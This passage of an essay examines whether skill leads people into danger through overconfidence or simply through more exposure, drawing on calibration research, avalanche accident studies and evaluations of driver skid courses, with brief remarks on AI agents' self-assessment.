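# Overconfidence and risk-taking by skilled people and AI agents

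## What overconfidence is and how skill can raise risk

Overconfidence is confidence that goes beyond what a person's results warrant. Researchers have offered it as an explanation for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. A surgeon who expects 98 of her next 100 operations to go well, and turns out to be right, is confident but not overconfident. To call someone overconfident, an observer needs a benchmark for how confident that person should have been.

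Skill makes any given act less dangerous. A practised driver holds the car through a bend where a learner would slide off the road. In most activities, skilled people therefore probably come to less harm than beginners, but in some they come to as much or more. A veteran mountaineering guide may put clients in greater danger than a novice guide does because the veteran leads harder climbs. He may have judged every one of those climbs correctly, or he may have come to trust himself too much. The accident record would look the same either way, so it's easy to confuse the two explanations.

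The same puzzle now arises for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a code editor. If users give an agent longer and more consequential work as it improves, it also has more chances to do damage.

### Three errors under one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three errors that researchers had been studying under the single name "overconfidence". Overestimation means rating one's own ability or chance of success higher than the results justify, like a student who thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement means rating oneself higher relative to others than the results justify. A student who believes she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself, whatever her score was.

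Overprecision means being more certain that a belief is accurate than is warranted. Researchers usually test for it by asking people a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and having them give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. If their confidence were warranted, about 90% of their ranges would contain the true value. In the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, less than half did.

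The distinction matters because you can infer little about the other errors from a finding about one, and two of them often move in opposite directions. It is also easy to miss. About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found had examined overestimation, and most of those had asked people how likely they were to have answered a particular question correctly, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of her answer has both overestimated her performance and put too much trust in a belief, so the method cannot separate the two errors. Asking an agent for the probability that it will complete one particular task creates the same ambiguity.

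### Calibration and discrimination

Stated probabilities can also be good on one of two measures, calibration and discrimination, and useless on the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the things a well-calibrated person gives an 80% chance, 80% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

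Suppose two technicians, Ann and Ben, each attempt 100 repairs and succeed at 60. Ann puts her chance of success at 60% before every repair. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help predict which repairs will fail. Ben says 95% before each of the 60 repairs that succeed and 85% before each of the 40 that fail. His discrimination is perfect, because every success got a higher forecast than every failure, but his forecasts average 91%, so he overestimates his success rate by 31 percentage points.

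A common score for discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher forecast than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting as half. Ann scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Ben scores 1. Once their employer knows Ben's habits, she can fix his problem herself by stopping any job for which he says less than 90%. She can't do the same with Ann, who can tell her how many failures to expect but not which jobs will fail.

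### From skill to danger

A little arithmetic keeps the possible explanations of expert accidents apart. Suppose someone acts *n* times in a year, each act fails with probability *p*, and each failure does an amount of harm *h*. Then

expected harm = *n* × *p* × *h*

Skill mainly lowers *p*. Suppose a novice goes out 10 times a year with a 2% chance of an accident each time, and an expert goes out 100 times with a 0.5% chance. If an accident is equally bad for both, the novice can expect 0.2 accidents a year and the expert 0.5. The expert is four times safer on each outing but can expect two and a half times the harm over the year. Their expected harm would be equal if the expert went out 40 times, or 20 times if she chose places where an accident does twice the damage. If the first accident would also be the last, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is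 18% for the novice and 39% for the expert. The value of *p* also depends on the terrain, so an expert on a hard face may well be more likely to fall than a beginner on a gentle slope.

Skill can lead to danger without any misjudgement, through exposure, which is how often someone acts and how dangerous the setting is. The expert knows that her chance of an accident is 0.5% on each outing and that she goes out 100 times, and she thinks the outings are worth the risk. She runs more risk than the novice without being overconfident. *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a study of age and confidence, raises the possibility that young men seem to make riskier choices simply because they tolerate more risk. One can still object to the expert's choice, especially if other people would bear the harm, but the objection is to what she values or to whether the choice was hers to make.

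She may instead think she is more skilled than she is, and so put her chance of an accident at 0.5% when it is really 2%. This is overestimation. Overplacement can lead to the same error if she knows that one outing in fifty ends in an accident but assumes that the figure applies to other people.

Or she may judge her own skill correctly but misjudge the hazard, for example if the snow is less stable than she believes or the patient has a rarer disease. Such a mistake isn't necessarily overconfidence. If she is 70% sure that a slope will hold, and 70% of such slopes do hold, her judgement is sound even though some slide. If she is 99% sure that a slope will hold, and one in ten such slopes slides, she is overprecise.

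Only misjudged ability and misjudged hazard can count as overconfidence, because both involve a belief that doesn't match a benchmark. Exposure alone involves no such belief.

In practice these explanations are hard to separate, because a wrong belief about *p* also changes *n*. Suppose an outing gives 1 unit of enjoyment and an accident takes away 100. Going out is then worthwhile only when *p* is below 1%. Someone whose true *p* is 2%, but who believes it is 0.5%, will go out every time, though she would stay at home if she knew the true figure. Her mistake increases her exposure, so high exposure doesn't show that someone has judged the risk correctly. Risk compensation (behaving less cautiously because one feels safer) is ambiguous in the same way. A driver who takes more risks after a skid course may be making a deliberate trade-off or may have misjudged how much safer he has become.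 To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs the failure rate per exposure in comparable settings and some record of what people believed beforehand, neither of which a count of accidents provides.

### Are the unskilled the overconfident ones?

The most famous study of skill and self-assessment found that the lowest scorers overestimated themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, grammar and logic in four experiments and asked them how well they had done. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at the 62nd. On a 20-question logic test, they thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly, on average, but had answered 9.6. The top quarter on that test scored at the 86th percentile and put themselves at the 68th.

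Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that doing a task well and judging whether one has done it well often take the same knowledge. A person who cannot write a grammatical sentence cannot spot an ungrammatical one either. The best students overestimated their classmates instead of themselves. In the grammar experiment, they estimated their raw scores almost exactly (16.9 against an actual 16.4), and they raised their percentile guesses after grading five classmates' tests. If this account is right, people stop overestimating themselves as they gain skill, so misjudging their own ability is a poor explanation for why experts get hurt.

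Much of the pattern would appear even if nobody were especially blind to their own ability, though. A test score is part ability and part luck, so the students with the lowest scores include some who are weak and some who had a bad day. Bad luck on the test doesn't lower students' estimates of themselves, so those estimates end up above their scores. Among the top scorers, good luck produces the opposite gap. This is regression to the mean. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes another cause. People in general are bad at guessing their own rank, so their guesses drift towards a common, flattering default. If every student guessed the 65th percentile regardless of ability, a student at the 12th would be 53 points too high and a student at the 87th only 22 points too low, which is close to the shape that Kruger and Dunning reported. *A Statistical Explanation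 of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) emphasises that the ends of the scale matter too, because someone near the bottom has hardly any room to guess too low.

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the regression objection and gave two replies. The first was that the bottom quarter misjudged their performance far more than the top quarter, which regression alone would not produce. People's default tendency to rate themselves flatteringly can explain that difference. The second reply is stronger. In their last experiment, they gave a random half of the 140 students about ten minutes of training in logic after the test. Bottom-quarter students who received it cut their estimate of their own score from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.0, while untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The bottom quarter's actual average was 0.3. Regression cannot explain that change. The training shows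 that people who learn the right method can then find their mistakes, but not whether the lack of that ability produces the general pattern.

McIntosh and colleagues tested the Dunning–Kruger effect on 151 people with visual reasoning puzzles. They measured skill on one set of 48 puzzles and took confidence ratings on a separate 90, so that luck on the first set could not affect results on the second. Weaker performers' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. But weaker performers were also less confident on average than strong ones, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern came overwhelmingly from the scores themselves rather than from any difference in self-insight. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports the same combination for a knowledge test, on which low scorers were poor at telling their right answers from their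 wrong ones but showed no excess confidence.

The dispute over whether the Dunning–Kruger effect is an artefact isn't quite over. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* reports that autistic participants judged themselves more accurately than non-autistic ones, and presents this as proof that the effect is not an artefact, since an artefact should be equally large in both groups. But an artefact will differ in size between the groups if one group's default guess is more flattering or its guesses are noisier.

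The finding that still holds is that less skilled people are worse at telling their good answers from their bad ones. This counts against any simple claim that skill causes overconfidence. Experts can still be overconfident, though, because confidence can rise with skill and still exceed accuracy.

### Hard tasks and easy ones

Task difficulty also affects self-assessment. Moore and Healy had 82 people each take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

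| Quiz | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

People overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Overplacement, the mistaken belief that one did better than others, showed the opposite pattern. It occurred on easy quizzes, while on hard ones people thought they had done worse than others.

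Moore and Healy explain both results without assuming vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough impression of how it went and a prior expectation of how such quizzes usually go, and she blends them:

estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × impression

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets less reliable. A person knows less about other people's performance than about her own, so *w* is larger when she estimates theirs. Suppose she expected a score of 5 but scored 1, and *w* is 0.2 for herself and 0.4 for others. She would estimate her own score at 1.8 and other people's at 2.6. If she had scored 9, she would estimate 8.2 for herself and 7.4 for others. These weights are invented, but any weights give the same pattern if *w* is larger for others.

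Overprecision persisted at every level of difficulty. Ranges to which people assigned about 90% probability contained the true score only 73% of the time. Overprecision was worst before people had seen a quiz, when their ranges contained the score only 55% of the time. Participants received full results after every round, but the errors in their estimates of their own scores did not steadily decline over the 18 rounds.

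These results come from trivia quizzes in a laboratory, so they may not apply to activities such as mountaineering. In Moore and Healy's account, people overestimate their performance when a task is harder than they expected. A skilled person rarely has this problem with familiar tasks. She will tend to underrate her performance a little while ranking herself above others. Drivers do seem to develop this way, as beginners think they are worse than average and experienced drivers think they are better. But if the same person takes on a task harder than any she has practised and expects the usual difficulty, the theory predicts that she will overestimate her performance. Skilled people are more likely to end up in this situation, because beginners are seldom invited to attempt such tasks.

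Direct comparisons of experts with novices give mixed results. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study in which information technology professionals estimated facts about their field more accurately than undergraduates did. The professionals also gave narrower ranges, which roughly cancelled their gain in accuracy, and both groups' 90% ranges contained the true value less than half the time. In *Faster, more accurate, more confident?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 30 expert and 30 novice football referees judge fouls on video. The experts were more accurate and more overconfident, especially when they had to decide fast. I would not rely much on this study's finding about overconfidence, even setting aside the small sample.

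The overconfidence index counts wrong calls made with a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, so a confident referee who is nearly always right can be rated more overconfident than one who never reports confidence that high.

### Where experience teaches and where it misleads

Some experts are almost perfectly calibrated. When the meteorologists in one study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, and researchers have found nearly the same accuracy among experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses. Clinical psychologists and political pundits predict only slightly better than novices. Larrick and Feiler trace the difference to the settings in which these people learn. They use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, and wicked ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. For example, a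 weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, while a psychologist may never find out whether a patient had the condition.

Feedback can mislead even when there is plenty of it. A manager sees how the people she hired turn out but not how the rejected candidates would have done, so she cannot tell whether her criteria work. Feedback also doesn't help when the outcome is unpredictable. An analyst can learn to value a company, but changes in its share price are close to random, so he learns very little from watching them for years.

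Rare accidents make an environment especially wicked for learning to judge danger. If one slope slides on 1 outing in 1,000 and another on 1 in 100, a skier who makes 100 trips has a 90% chance of avoiding a slide every time on the first and a 37% chance on the second. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that she is on the safer slope, because it is only about two and a half times as likely there, even though the other slope is ten times as dangerous. Her turns will improve a great deal over the same 100 trips, because a bad turn makes her fall immediately. Someone who practises such an activity for years may become highly skilled but still judge its danger poorly, with no signal that their judgement hasn't kept up with their skill.

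Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define the distinction more generally. They call an environment kind when the setting where people acquire information closely matches the setting where they use it, and wicked when it doesn't. On this definition, even excellent feedback does not protect an expert who applies her lessons in a different setting. Larrick and Feiler warn that experts who don't notice where their field ends keep an expert's confidence without an expert's accuracy. They also describe an experiment in which consumers who already knew a lot about a subject learned less about a new allergy medicine than consumers who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When a cue marked the information as new, the knowledgeable consumers paid attention and learned more than the others.

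## Trained skiers and guides in avalanche terrain

Backcountry skiers ski outside resorts, where no patrol closes dangerous slopes. In a slab avalanche, a weak layer of snow gives way and the stiffer snow on top of it slides off, usually on a slope of 30 to 45 degrees. *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States* (McCammon, 2000) found that the victim or someone in the victim's party triggered the avalanche in 90% of accidents, so most accidents start with someone's decision to go onto a slope.

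Avalanche courses are meant to improve that decision, but they could also make people bolder. In January 1993, three skiers who had just finished a two-day course left the marked boundary of the Vail ski area in Colorado, confident that they could find safe skiing. The ski patrol had warned them about the conditions, and fresh slides were visible nearby. They chose a steep gully loaded with wind-blown snow and set off an avalanche that killed one of them. McCammon wanted to know whether training generally made people bolder.

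### How training changed the risks that victims took

McCammon reviewed 546 recreational avalanche incidents in the United States between 1972 and 2000, excluding guided trips. He could determine the victims' training in 344 of them, and he classified each party by its best-trained member.

He then gave each accident two scores. The hazard score counts how many of seven warning signs were present, among them a high avalanche forecast, a recent slide nearby and fresh wind-blown snow. The mitigation score counts how many of six precautions the party took, such as wearing rescue beacons, agreeing on a plan and exposing as few people as possible at a time. He combined the two in a risk quotient:

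risk quotient = hazard score / (1 + mitigation score)

Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a party took no precautions. A party that met three warning signs and took two precautions would have a quotient of 3 / (1 + 2) = 1. McCammon calculated the quotient for each level of training from the median scores.

| Highest training in the party | Median hazard score | Median mitigation score | Risk quotient |
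|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Awareness of avalanches, no course | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| Basic (at least a one- or two-day course) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| Advanced (several courses and years of experience) | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.48 |

The advanced group's quotient is about half the untrained group's, entirely because the advanced group took more precautions. Both groups had a median hazard score of 2.1, so with as few precautions as the untrained group, the advanced group would also have had a quotient of 1.00. Only the basic group's hazard score differed from the untrained group's by more than chance would readily explain, and it was higher.

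The basic group's extra hazard seems to have cancelled a little under half of the improvement from its precautions. With those precautions and the untrained group's hazard score, its quotient would have been 0.66, but the extra hazard raised it to 0.81.

These are rough figures. The quotient gives a shovel the same weight as a travelling companion, and McCammon cautions that it compares groups of victims and is not a probability. In the formula for expected harm, the hazard score stands in for *p*, the chance that a trip goes wrong, and the mitigation score for *h*, the harm if it does. The quotient has no term for *n*, the number of trips.

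McCammon suggests several reasons why people with basic training faced the most hazard. One is that they imitate experts too early. An experienced skier recognises a familiar type of slope and acts on that recognition, which works only if she has seen many slopes. Someone who has taken one course may be relying on one memory of riding the same slope last weekend, when nothing happened.

Frightening lessons may also backfire. A student who has learned that avalanches sweep away careless skiers may see his friends ski dangerous slopes and come home safely. He may then decide that his instructors exaggerated and take some chances himself to find out how dangerous the slopes really are. Another possible explanation is risk compensation, in which students feel safer with their new skills and so choose steeper slopes. If the added risk had fully offset the benefit of their skills, the quotient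 would have stayed at 1.00 for every group, so risk compensation can explain only part of the pattern.

A skier who trusts one lucky memory has misjudged the hazard, whereas one who compensates for his new precautions may not have misjudged anything.

### Familiar slopes

McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, extended the work to 715 accidents up to 2003. He again counted seven warning signs, with slightly different definitions. Nearly three quarters of the accidents happened with at least three of the signs present, and the number of signs present did not fall significantly with training. Many of these people knew how to read the signs, so he looked for reasons they might have gone ahead anyway.

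He attributed this to their reliance on rules of thumb that work well in everyday life but fail in avalanche terrain. One of these is familiarity. On a slope she knows, a skier does what she did last time without assessing the slope again. This is usually sensible because the angle, gullies and trees stay the same, but the layers of snow change. Ten visits without an avalanche make the slope feel safe, but she learns little from them about the snow that fell last night. Avalanche terrain is also a wicked learning environment, where a lucky visit feels the same as a well-judged one.

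McCammon's friend Steve, an experienced skier with avalanche training, died in an avalanche in an area where he had been less than a week earlier. On a stormy day with high avalanche danger, he and two partners chose a popular route they thought they could manage. They discussed the conditions with another party and agreed that careful route-finding was the key to safety. Ten minutes later, they set off a slide from the slope above them.

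McCammon compared 211 accidents in terrain familiar to the party with 56 in unfamiliar terrain and found that more warning signs had been present in the familiar terrain. The difference was largest for parties with advanced training, which had faced about as much hazard in familiar terrain as parties with little or no training. He concluded that these highly trained parties had greatly overestimated how much safer a familiar slope is.

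This is the most direct evidence in McCammon's work that skilled people misjudge danger, but it rests on few accidents. Only 72 of the parties had advanced training, and he knew whether the terrain was familiar in only 267 of the 715 cases. If he knew this about as often for the advanced parties as for the rest, the comparison includes fewer than 30 advanced parties. He also tested six rules of thumb at four levels of training, and marked results as marginally significant when chance would produce them up to 10% of the time. At that threshold, two or three of the 24 tests would pass by chance.

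An earlier round of the study, *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2002), gives a further reason for caution. McCammon examined familiarity and three other rules of thumb in 598 accidents. In his summary, he lists the other three as significant in many accidents but doesn't mention familiarity.

### Leaders and onlookers

Parties of friends often have an informal leader, who may be the best judge of snow or may just be the oldest, the best skier or the most assertive. The expert halo is the tendency to assume from a good general impression of this person that he knows about avalanches. McCammon compared 133 accident parties that had a clear leader with 465 that had no leader or unclear leadership. The parties with a clear leader had faced more warning signs, and the gap grew with group size.

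The effect was strongest where the leader had little or no avalanche training, although its name suggests a problem with experts. Untrained parties with a leader exposed themselves to more hazard than untrained parties without one. Trained leaders did not do significantly worse than trained groups that decided together. If there was a mistake, it was largely that followers overrated the leader's skill. This can happen without the leader being overconfident, though a leader whom everyone trusts may well become more confident.

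Another possible explanation is that parties with ambitious goals may be more likely to have a leader, because someone had to propose the goal and persuade the others. The goal would then account for both the leader and the hazard, and replacing the leader with a vote on the day might change little.

The presence of other people seems to have affected trained and untrained parties in opposite ways. Psychologists have found that an audience makes people bolder with skills they are sure of and more careful with skills they doubt. Among the accident parties McCammon studied, those with formal training had faced significantly more warning signs if they had met other people beforehand than if they had met no one, while those without it had faced slightly fewer.

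For the advanced group, familiar ground and the presence of others were together associated with three to four more warning signs out of seven. McCammon also correlated the number of his six cues present before each accident with the number of warning signs, and found a correlation of 0.29 for untrained parties and 0.56 for those with advanced training. He notes that thorough accident reports tend to record more of both, which would produce some correlation even if the cues influenced no one.

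McCammon attributes the results only partly to error. The number of warning signs stayed about the same at every level of training, so he suggests that the victims accepted danger in exchange for enjoyment and used their training to get into avalanche terrain in dangerous conditions. This is the exposure explanation, and it is in slight tension with his claim that familiar slopes deceived them. Both could be true of different people, or of one person on different days.

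### What accident records leave out

All of these comparisons are between people who had accidents. McCammon acknowledges this limit in both studies and says his data can show correlations but not causes. *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* (Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that avalanche teachers adopted his conclusions without his warnings.

Studying only accidents can hide the effect of good judgement. Suppose that a dangerous slope slides under one party in 1,000 and a safe slope never slides. If untrained skiers make half of their 100,000 trips on dangerous slopes, they have 50 accidents, while trained skiers who make 5% of their 100,000 trips on such slopes have 5. Every accident happened on a dangerous slope, so the victims in both groups have the same hazard scores, even though the trained skiers chose dangerous slopes a tenth as often. McCammon's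 finding that trained victims had faced as much hazard as untrained ones could therefore be true even if avalanche courses work very well.

The basic group's higher score is harder to explain this way. Better reporting might account for some of it, since people who have taken a course are more likely to notice and mention snow collapsing under their feet. McCammon found more reports of collapsing among trained victims but judged that they made little difference to the results.

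Accident counts have the same weakness as hazard scores. Of the 267 accidents for which McCammon knew whether the terrain was familiar, 79% happened on familiar ground, which he took as a sign that skiers trust such ground too much. But if skiers also make 79% of their trips on familiar ground, it is just as dangerous as unfamiliar ground. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about training, since people who take courses may be keener and spend more days in the mountains.

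A separate difficulty is that local knowledge can justify some boldness. McCammon grants that regulars may know a slope's history, its snow layers and how much other skiers have stabilised it. Suppose that strangers face a 1 in 500 chance of a slide when two warning signs are present, and that regulars, who know the best line across the slope, face the same chance only when four are present. If neither group will accept a higher risk than that, the regulars will ski with more warning signs present, and their accidents will involve more warning signs, even though they take the same risk as the strangers and judge it equally well.

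Johnson and colleagues also object that nobody has defined "familiar". A slope could be familiar because one member of the party has skied it once, or because all of them ski it every week. They may know the terrain well but not how the snow has changed since their last visit. These differences matter for the mechanism, because someone who has followed the snow all winter knows things about it that someone returning after a month away doesn't.

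Hindsight also makes the decision to cross a slope look foolish, because once the slope has slid, anyone can see that it was an avalanche path. McCammon chose signs of danger that he thought both victims and investigators could easily have seen. The most common was an obvious avalanche path, present in 82% of accidents. He could not count the equally obvious paths that parties crossed without incident.

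### Skiers who had not been in accidents

Experiments with hypothetical trips avoid the bias of studying only trips that ended in accidents. Johnson and colleagues describe one by Furman and colleagues, who gave 266 people on introductory avalanche courses six short descriptions of a day's skiing and asked how likely they would be to ski the slope. The descriptions varied in details such as the avalanche forecast, which affected the answers most. Participants also said they were more likely to ski the slope if they had skied it many times before or if a clear leader suggested it.

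The experimenters set the cues themselves, so this study gives better evidence than the accident records do that familiarity and leadership change what people are willing to do. It doesn't show that the change is a mistake, since the participants might reasonably have thought a familiar slope was safer. Everyone in the study was taking a first course, so it could not test whether familiarity affects experts more than beginners.

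In *Who's at risk in the backcountry?*, Mannberg, Hendrikx and colleagues (2018) asked people recruited through Norwegian skiing websites to consider four runs down a mountain, two gentle and two steep, with the same snow and the same forecast. Participants chose the run they would prefer and said which runs they would accept if someone else in the group wanted to ski them. Of the 467 people who gave full answers, 81% rated themselves as strong or better in the backcountry, and 45% had no formal avalanche training. The main analysis used the 333 who ranked the danger of the runs as the researchers had intended.

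People who rated their own skill higher were more likely to prefer a steep run, but beginners were as willing as experts to follow someone else down one. Formal training did not predict which run people preferred, but 41% of those without training would follow someone down a steep run, compared with 22% of those with it. Mannberg and colleagues suggest that training gives people the confidence to refuse.

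Skilled skiers seem to prefer steep runs more because they enjoy them than because they fail to see the danger. People's willingness to ski a run depended strongly on how risky they thought it was, which the researchers asked about separately from skill. But participants rated their own skill, so the skilled group will include some who only think they are skilled. It is also easier to turn down a run on a questionnaire than to turn back below a slope of fresh snow with friends waiting.

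Mannberg, Hendrikx and Johnson (2018), in *Are they experts?*, asked 1,209 backcountry riders in Norway and North America to rate their ability to manage avalanche terrain. The ratings largely followed experience and knowledge, which suggests that confidence in this group is at least partly tied to competence. But men rated themselves substantially higher than women with the same training and experience, so men, women or both must have misjudged their ability. People who had been in an avalanche or had a close call also rated themselves higher than those who had not. They may have drawn the wrong lesson from surviving, or they may have been riding for longer and so had more chances to encounter an avalanche. The survey did not test skill independently, so it cannot show how many of the riders overestimated themselves.

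Questioning people before and after a course is a more direct way to find out whether courses cause overconfidence. Greene, Hendrikx and Johnson (2022), in *The Impact of Avalanche Education on Risk Perception, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, did this with 184 skiers and snowboarders on a ten-hour course in Montana. Participants looked at photographs of seven slopes, each with a note of its angle and snow conditions. The researchers had classed two slopes as safe, two as risky and three as uncertain. Participants rated each slope's risk from 0 to 7, then said how confident they were in the rating and whether they would ski the slope.

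After the course, participants rated the risky and uncertain slopes as more dangerous than before, and the safe slopes as safer. They became less willing to ski the uncertain slopes and somewhat more willing to ski the safe ones. If the researchers had classed the slopes correctly, participants had become better at telling dangerous slopes from safe ones, which forecasters call discrimination. This suggests that the course helped, and it is evidence against the theory that training makes people reckless.

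Their confidence also rose a great deal, for every type of slope. Novices gained the most, and after ten hours of teaching they were about as confident as people with years of experience. We cannot tell from the study whether this was too much confidence, because a confidence rating of 6 out of 7 is not a probability and nobody knew whether the slopes in the photographs would have slid. Among people who rated a slope as equally risky, the more confident were more likely to say they would ski it, which gives some cause for concern.

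Greene and colleagues also cite interviews with people who had finished a longer course. Those who had since been into the mountains had found out how hard it was to apply what they had learned, and they were less confident than those who had not yet gone. If this pattern is general, confidence peaks just after a course and partly wears off with practice. The skiers at Vail had only just finished their course, so their confidence may have been near its peak.

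The Montana study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from seeing the same photographs twice. Participants answered the second survey within days of finishing the course, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave later in the season. The study measured only choices about single slopes, but Greene and colleagues point out that a course may also lead people to spend more days in the backcountry and seek out harder terrain. They leave open whether the gains in skill would make up for the added risk.

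Researchers have barely begun to answer that question. *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Hetland and colleagues, 2025) covers 70 peer-reviewed papers published up to the end of 2022. Only four were mainly about avalanche education and two about experience. Just three used random sampling, and most relied on whoever was easy to recruit, which tends to mean people who already care about avalanche safety. The review doesn't include McCammon's studies, because he published them in conference proceedings and a newsletter. It leaves open whether education reduces people's exposure to danger or draws them into dangers they don't fully appreciate.

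They also point out that the avalanche hazard has little to do with skiing skill, which does nothing to hold the snow in place. In other extreme sports, people who believe more strongly in their own ability take more risk, but a climber's ability at least helps keep him on the rock.

### The Castle Peak avalanche

Most of this evidence concerns recreational skiers. Professional guides have more training than almost any of them, and they make decisions for paying clients. On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California struck a party of 15 people, four of them guides. Nine died, including three of the guides.

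A report released by the guiding company suggests that the guides did not recognise the avalanche path. If that is right, they misjudged the hazard rather than knowingly accepting it. This does not by itself show that they were overconfident, since well-calibrated guides also misjudge slopes, and these guides may never have considered whether a slide could reach the route.

Such a failure could have happened because the guides had used the route often and no slide had ever hit it, or because they didn't know the terrain well enough to see where a slide would run. The failure is therefore not evidence that familiarity misled them. The clients' trust in their guides is not evidence of an expert halo either, because an expert halo means crediting someone with skill they lack, and it normally makes sense to follow a guide.

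The Sierra Avalanche Center, which forecasts avalanche danger in the area, has analysed the accident, and Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, has issued citations. Avalanche specialists can work out how the slide happened and which warning signs were visible. A citation alleges that an employer broke a safety rule, which can happen without anyone on the mountain being overconfident. A guide can also misjudge a slope when the employer has followed every rule.

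A single disaster also can't show whether guides run more risk than other skiers. To judge whether these guides were overconfident, we would need to know how likely they thought an avalanche was before they set out, but three of the four people who could have told us are dead.

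## Drivers who take skid courses

Most of the avalanche studies compared people who had chosen to take a course with people who hadn't. Driving allows a better test, because some governments have made every new driver take a skid course, which teaches them to control a car on slippery surfaces. Researchers could then check whether these drivers had fewer accidents.

### Compulsory courses in Norway and Finland

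In 1979 Norway began training new drivers in two phases, each with a course in night driving and a course in driving on slippery roads. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured how the courses affected accident risk. The courses in phase 1, the basic training, had no effect. In phase 2, the night course lowered accident risk for a couple of years and the slippery-road course raised it, both only among men.

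Training was compulsory, so reckless drivers can't have been more likely than others to sign up. The timing of phase 2 is also unlikely to explain the result. If young men simply start to drive more around then, the night course should have looked harmful too.

Glad suggested that the slippery-road course, by concentrating on car control, may have given men too much faith in their skill and made them less wary of ice, so that they drove less carefully (recounted in Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008, *Differensiert føreropplæring*). Accident figures alone can't confirm that the men became more confident, less wary or less careful. The explanation also has to account for the phase 1 course, which covered the same subject and did no harm. Perhaps learners in that phase had driven so little that they didn't have much confidence for a course to inflate.

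Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. To evaluate the change, a team that included Katila and Keskinen sent a questionnaire to 41,000 randomly selected new drivers, half licensed in 1989, before the reform, and half in 1990. About three quarters replied. The course made no difference to accidents on slippery roads, for men or women. In a second survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident about slippery roads and less afraid of them.

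In Finland, confidence rose without an increase in accidents. The Finnish team argued that confidence need not make drivers less safe, because safety depends on how and for what purpose they use their skills. However, the two groups probably drove through different winters, so a mild or harsh one could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to evaluate a Norwegian course for drivers of heavy vehicles. The simplest compared drivers who had taken the course with drivers who hadn't, and found a significantly higher accident risk among those who had. But the two groups may have differed in other ways. The second method partly corrected for this by comparing each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry ones, and the third used a regression. Both also found an increase in risk, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Christensen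 and Glad concluded that the course had not reduced accidents, but they could not be sure it had increased them.

Later summaries sometimes overstate how uniform these results are. International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training* says that skid training led to more crashes in both Norway and Finland, but the large Finnish survey does not support the claim about Finland. *What is the effect of skid courses?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, is closer to the evidence. It concludes that short courses on getting out of a skid don't work, and may do harm if drivers come to rely too much on the skill they think they have.

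### Confidence without skill

A skid course might do harm by giving drivers real skill that makes them bolder, or by leading them to believe they have skill they don't. An experiment published in 1996 by the Swedish researcher Gregersen helps distinguish between these explanations.

He randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups at a practice area in Stockholm. Both groups trained for 30 minutes in a car with equipment that imitates a slippery road. Instructors tried to make the "skill" group as good as possible at braking and swerving in an emergency. They taught the "insight" group that their ability to do this might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, the learners estimated their own skill and took a test of it. The skill group rated themselves higher than the insight group did, but performed no better.

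The two groups drove equally well, but the skill group overestimated their ability more. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more overconfident learners were all placed in one group. There was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the skill training raised confidence or the insight training lowered it. The experiment also didn't measure accidents, and with only 53 learners, Gregersen could have missed a small difference in driving skill.

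Half an hour of practice made the skill group feel more skilled, but they were no better than people who had spent the time learning their limits. This is therefore not a case of skill leading to danger. A longer course that improved their driving might have brought their ability closer to their opinion of it.

Skids are also rare, so a driver who learns to recover from one may not need the technique again for years. Her skill can fade without her noticing. Her confidence may last longer, because nothing contradicts it.

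### Racing drivers

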